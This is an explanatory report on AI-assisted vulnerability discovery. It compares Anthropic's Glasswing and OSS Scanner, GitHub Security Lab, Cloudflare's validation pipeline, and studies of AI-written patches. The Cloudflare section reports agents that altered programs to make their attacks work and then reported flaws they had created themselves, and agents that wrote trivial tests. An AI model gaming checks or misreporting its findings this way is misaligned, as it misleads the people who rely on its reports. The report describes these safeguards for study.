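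In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected in June that almost none of the vulnerabilities had patches and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its claims. Anthropic had said that few vulnerabilities had patches partly because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. It said some maintainers had also released fixes without an advisory, which made the fixes hard to count. But it acknowledged that its reports were adding work to an overloaded system, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

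By 2 November, the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May were all more than five months old, so the 90-day period no longer explains the delay in fixing them. Even if all 629 known patches had been for these reports, they would cover only 39% of them. The true share could be somewhat higher if Anthropic missed some fixes or if many of the early reports were duplicates. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of all 5,087 reports by then, so most reports had received an answer but not a known fix.

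### Where the figure of 90% comes from

ZenML's *AI-Powered Vulnerability Discovery and Patching at Scale* (2026), a summary of an Anthropic talk, states that several teams reported true positive rates of "up to 90%" when they gave Claude a well-documented threat model. A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they could reach and which protections already exist.

The summary does not state how many findings there were, who judged them, or whether the rate was measured before or after another agent removed false alarms. "Up to" also means other teams did worse. The claim is easy to confuse with Glasswing's 90.6%, which is based on 1,752 findings and whose judges are identified. It is better read as a reason to write a threat model than as an estimate of precision.

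The talk recommends six steps: write the threat model, build an isolated copy of the system, search for flaws, verify them, rank them and repair them. The verifier tries to refute each report, and receives only the report and the location of the flaw. It is separate from the finder because a finder that checks its own work may discard real flaws too early.

The talk's invented example, a Python service for customer orders, shows why the threat model matters. An agent finds an SQL injection like the one at the start of this report, and the verifier confirms it by extracting customer data from the test copy. The automated ranking rates the flaw as severe, but a person lowers the rating because a firewall blocks such attacks and only warehouse staff can reach the service, facts that no agent could have learned from the code alone. The flaw still needs repair, but it is less urgent.

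### Reports without a human check

Open-source projects can opt in to OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service that periodically scans their code. Maintainers receive the reports as soon as a scan finishes, with no human review beforehand, and check the findings themselves. When the service launched in October 2026, Anthropic said it had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand.

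Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for established projects that can already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws, and acknowledges that many others are overwhelmed. The service's selection criteria resemble those of OSS-Fuzz and include how many people depend on the software and whether it handles untrusted input.

Maintainers learn of real flaws sooner when reports skip the review, but they have to identify the false alarms themselves. About 6 in 100 of these reports would be false if the 94.2% rate held, but that rate comes from candidates selected for severity, so there is no published basis for expecting it here.

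### GitHub Security Lab's human check

Peter Stöckli, a researcher at GitHub Security Lab, says in an interview with Zorz (2026), *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, that a person validates every report before maintainers receive it. This leaves the work of ruling out false alarms to the lab. Each report includes a proof of concept, and the researchers usually send it from their own accounts so that maintainers know whom to ask. They also help write and test the fix.

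Stöckli believes this combination contributes to the lab's fix rate of 95%. The rate covers reports that a researcher has already accepted, so it doesn't show how many of the agents' raw findings were false. Flaws are also easier to fix when the report comes with help, so the rate partly measures the lab's support for maintainers.

The agents begin by listing a program's components, the points where outside data enters, and what users are meant to be able to do. This helps them tell flaws from intended behavior. For instance, a library function that runs commands may be doing what its developers intended. It becomes a vulnerability if running commands is an unintended side effect, and an attacker can exploit it only if untrusted data can reach it.

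The lab started with flaws in logins and permissions, partly because Stöckli had worked on such systems. Language models are also good at noticing inconsistencies, such as a permission check missing from one web address but present at several similar ones.

Stöckli also warns that detailed prompts can now restrict an agent's search too much, although earlier models needed more guidance. The lab compares prompts and removes any instruction with no visible benefit. According to ZenML's summary, several teams similarly made their prompts about half as specific for newer models, for example by asking where untrusted data enters a trusted part of the system instead of listing types of flaw.

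Neither account gives measurements, so the size of the effect is unknown. The advice may also apply more to finders than to verifiers, since detailed instructions may have helped the verifier of Burp Suite's alerts.

### Cloudflare's pipeline

The internet company Cloudflare filters findings mostly with agents and tests. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system that searched 128 of the company's repositories, which contain Python, C, Rust, Go, Lua and TypeScript. The agents that look for flaws must state who the attacker is and which protection the flaw would break. An ordinary program then checks that the files they name exist, and a separate agent tries to disprove the finding.

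Cloudflare also requires a test that demonstrates the flaw on the original code. It added this rule because agents sometimes changed the program to make their attack work and then reported the flaw they had created. Other agents wrote tests that proved only the obvious, such as that a function for running commands runs commands. Letting the agents that search for flaws compile and crash small programs in isolation improved quality the most. These agents also had access to Semgrep's static analyser but did not use it in a month.

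Findings that survive go to a second system, which runs on a different model and also receives findings from another source. It merges duplicates and uses information about the company's live systems to judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw. By June 2026, the totals were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates | 20,799 |
| Survived the first validation | 12,057 |
| In the second system, including the other source | 13,841 |
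| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Low risk or assigned to the wrong repository | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

In the first stage, 58% of the candidates survived. The other 42% included duplicates, findings that somebody still had to reproduce by hand, and findings that Cloudflare handled elsewhere, so not all of them were false. Cloudflare says its process reduces candidates by roughly 65%. This figure appears to come from comparing the 7,245 final findings with the 20,799 raw candidates, although some of the final findings came from the other source.

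The share of findings rejected in the first validation fell from 40% to 11%, which Cloudflare attributes to better information about each repository. The finders may have made fewer mistakes, but a more lenient validator would also lower the rejection rate. Cloudflare does not report a precision figure from human review of a random sample, which could distinguish the two explanations. People do review each proposed repair before it enters the code.

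A single run of the first, simpler version of Cloudflare's system found only about half of the flaws that several runs found together. The full system still finds new flaws when it scans the same code again. Cloudflare makes no claim about recall, the share of all existing flaws that the system finds.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The published percentages look comparable, but they measure different things:

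| Programme | Published result | Share of what | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, May | 90.6% real | 1,752 findings rated high or critical by the model | Security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic |
| Glasswing, November | 94.2% real | 6,376 reviewed findings | Security firms |
| Teams in Anthropic's talk | Up to 90% real | Not stated | Not stated |
| MDASH pilot | 56% fixed | 99 reports already checked by people | Maintainers |
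| GitHub Security Lab | 95% fixed | Reports already checked by people | Maintainers |
| Cloudflare | 58% survived | 20,799 raw candidates | A program and an agent |

The MDASH pilot's 56% counts flaws that were fixed, whereas Glasswing's figure counts flaws that security firms confirmed. A fix requires a maintainer to accept the flaw, find time and write a repair, so the lower figure does not mean that the pilot's reports were worse. Maintainers are known to have patched 12% of the reports that Anthropic sent, but that figure is not fairly comparable with 56% either, because the pilot covered six projects, supplied proposed fixes and checked every report first.

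Definitions of a real flaw also vary. Glasswing counts bugs that are already known or that maintainers may decide not to fix, while Cloudflare excludes duplicates and low-risk findings from its final total. Some of Glasswing's true positives would not be counted under Cloudflare's rules.

The number of missed flaws is unknown for all of these programmes, and for Refute-or-Promote, which has four CVEs. A high percentage may therefore partly reflect cautious reporting. A fair comparison would require several teams to search the same code and the same people to judge the findings without knowing which team made them.

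### Advice to maintainers

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a guide for developers in October 2026. In its announcement, OpenSSF (2026) recommends starting with a short prompt and a hint about where to look, and building a more elaborate system later. It also advises running the search several times, with different approaches, until further runs stop finding anything useful. However, the studies of repeated scans showed that reaching this point does not prove the code is safe.

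The guide also recommends separate steps for finding flaws and confirming them, because an agent that does both at once often dismisses real vulnerabilities. Cloudflare separates the steps too, as do the teams in Anthropic's talk. After fixing a flaw, developers should add a test or an analysis rule that would detect it if it returned.

Proposed fixes need checking as much as reports do. Wheeler (2026), in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, summarises a study by the security company 1Password in which models repaired complex vulnerabilities without materially changing the program's behaviour only 26% of the time. In 53.9% of cases, the repair left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

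Reviewers later found that some of the study's prompts had asked for the wrong fix or had forbidden testing. They calculated that 86% of the patches (2,634 of 3,067) stopped the supplied attack. They considered this figure far too high as a measure of complete repairs, because a patch can block one attack and leave the flaw open to others.

PatchBench tested whether agents' patches for C and C++ code removed the flaw itself and left the program working. The best agent repaired 59% of the 213 vulnerabilities, and 67 were not repaired by any agent. Wheeler notes that models do better when a repair affects only one line or a few neighbouring ones. A proposed fix can save a maintainer time, but OpenSSF advises running automated tests and having another person review the change before merging it.
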